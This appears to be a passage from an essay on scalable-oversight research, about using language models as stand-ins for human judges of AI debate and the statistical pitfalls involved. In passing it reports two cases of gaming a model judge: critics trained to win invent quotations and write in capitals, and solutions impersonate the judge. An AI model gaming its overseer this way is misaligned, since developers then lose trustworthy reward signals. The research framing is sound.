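Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so concluded it must be correct.

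In a single case, becoming more confident in a wrong answer can be reasonable. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Someone who starts 75 percent confident should rise to 80 percent if they find no contradiction and drop to 33 percent if they find one. Average confidence in wrong answers, measured in log odds, should therefore fall. In the experiment it rose, so people must have given too much weight to evidence for the AI's answer or too little to evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

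Recchia and colleagues tested no model judges, and they point to other work in which language models also show confirmation bias, so their results aren't evidence that people are worse judges than models. But a model standing in for a person usually has a different task. It reads a transcript and gives a verdict, without the 20 minutes of research in which the people in this study went wrong. A model could pass such a test and still fail as they did when doing its own research. Recchia and colleagues suggest showing judges the AI's own answer before the protocol begins. Experimenters could do the same with models, let them search, and record their confidence at each stage.

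### Training the judge to imitate people

If a model judges differently from people, one remedy is to train it on human verdicts. Google DeepMind researchers who had worked on the 2024 experiments said afterwards that they were training their model judges to be better proxies for human judges, in order to speed up research. They still expected to use people when aligning a real model, and would want much more validation before letting models replace them. But for the 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without any such training.

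Training a judge on human verdicts requires people to judge many examples under every protocol the experimenter wants to compare, since a model trained on people's reactions to debates may not predict their reactions to a lone consultant. The verdicts also go out of date. Critics trained to win invent quotations and write in capital letters, and a judge trained only on people's responses to polite debaters may respond to these critics quite differently from how people would.

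A language model standing in for a human judge also has to copy human weaknesses, which developers normally don't want in a judge. If it resists a trick that fools people, the experimenter may approve a protocol that fails with people.

### Correcting the model's verdicts

A cheaper approach is to leave the model as it is and measure how far off it is. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), Kim objects to the usual practice, in which researchers check that a model agrees with people on a small sample, then throw the human ratings away and rely on the model. Kim would have the model rate everything, have people rate a random subsample, and combine the two:

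estimate = average model score + average of (human score − model score) in the subsample

Suppose a model judges 2,000 debates and is right in 76 percent of them. People judge a random 100 of these debates and are right in 61, while the model is right in 74 of the same 100. The model scores 13 points higher than people on this subsample, so we estimate that people would be right in 76 − 13, or 63 percent, of all 2,000 debates.

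This estimate is right on average even if the model is a terrible judge, because the experimenter decides at random which debates people see. A better model only makes it more precise. To find out how many human verdicts are necessary, let *m* be the number that would be enough without a model. If the model judges *N* debates and people judge a share π of them, the estimate is equally precise when

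1/*m* = (1/*N*) × [1 + (1 − *R*<sup>2</sup>)(1 − π)/π]

where *R*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in human scores that the model's scores predict. In Kim's example, *m* is 200, *R*<sup>2</sup> is 0.70 and the model rates 2,000 items. Then π is about 0.032, and 65 human ratings do the work of 200. More model ratings would hardly help, because the number of human ratings can never fall below *m*(1 − *R*<sup>2</sup>), which is 60 here.

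Verdicts on debates are much harder to predict than this. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o and the human judges were each right in about 70 percent of debates and agreed in 68 percent. That implies an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only about 0.06, so a study that needed 200 human verdicts would still need at least 189. For an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.70, two judges with this accuracy would have to agree in about 93 percent of debates. Part of the problem is that individual people disagree with one another, and no model can predict that. For debates like these, Kim's method protects the experimenter from a misleading model but saves very little money.

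An experiment needs somewhat fewer human ratings if people concentrate on the items where the model predicts their ratings badly. Suppose *R*<sup>2</sup> is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. To match 200 human ratings, the best split needs 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, whereas an even split needs about 101. The experimenter has to estimate *R*<sup>2</sup> from a pilot study, though, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small.

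The correction also doesn't help if the experimenter chose the judge because it gave the result they wanted. The checklist *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers who use model judges to report which models, prompts and settings they tried before settling on one. These choices matter for debate because, in one of the experiments on code, giving the judge a simpler prompt halved debate's advantage.

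### Asking several models

Another remedy is to use several judges and take the majority vote. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, and with seven judges, 87 percent. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time, however many judges there are.

Carro and colleagues found little benefit from adding more copies of the same model as judges. After a debate, the majority vote was right 53.8 percent of the time with three Claude Sonnet 4 judges and 56.3 percent with seven, which was not a significant improvement. They did not test voting with a mixture of models, where we would expect it to help.

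They did let mixed panels discuss the debates. When seven copies of Claude talked to each other, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels drawn from five models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. But the mixed judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference.

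Using unrelated judges costs more and may get harder if capable models are becoming more alike, but experimenters can at least choose judges by measured similarity instead of by brand. A stand-in should judge as people would, not score as high as possible, so it is better to run the whole experiment separately with each of several models. If the models rank the protocols differently, the ranking depends on the judge, and there is little reason to expect people's ranking to match any particular model's. Agreement among the models is somewhat reassuring, though they could all differ from people in the same way.

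### When the real judge is a model

All these remedies assume that the model stands in for a person. Many training pipelines have no such person, and the judge may be a model from the previous generation. Kenton and colleagues expect that training on feedback from AI judges could become the main way to train models on tasks without known answers, because one judge can assess many kinds of behaviour without anyone designing a separate reward for each.

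If so, the weaknesses of model judges are worth studying for their own sake. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted solutions that impersonated the judge, it didn't matter whether a person would have accepted them, since a developer using that judge would have had the same problem. The experiment should also measure mistakes that the judge and the model it oversees have in common, because a real judge from the previous generation would probably make many of the same mistakes as its successor. Experimenters don't need to inject beliefs or imitate human errors, and they can afford large experiments.

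This is a good argument for experiments like theirs, but a finding about one model judge may not hold for the next, which may have lost the old weaknesses and acquired new ones. Researchers would have to repeat the tests with each generation. A developer who noticed a trick could also update the judge during training instead of keeping it frozen.

The argument works best where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues also want to use oversight protocols for subjective value judgments and for trade-offs between competing goals. In those cases, what people would conclude after careful thought is at least part of what makes an answer right. If a model judge's verdicts systematically differ from those conclusions, it gives the wrong reward, and developers can only find that out by asking people.
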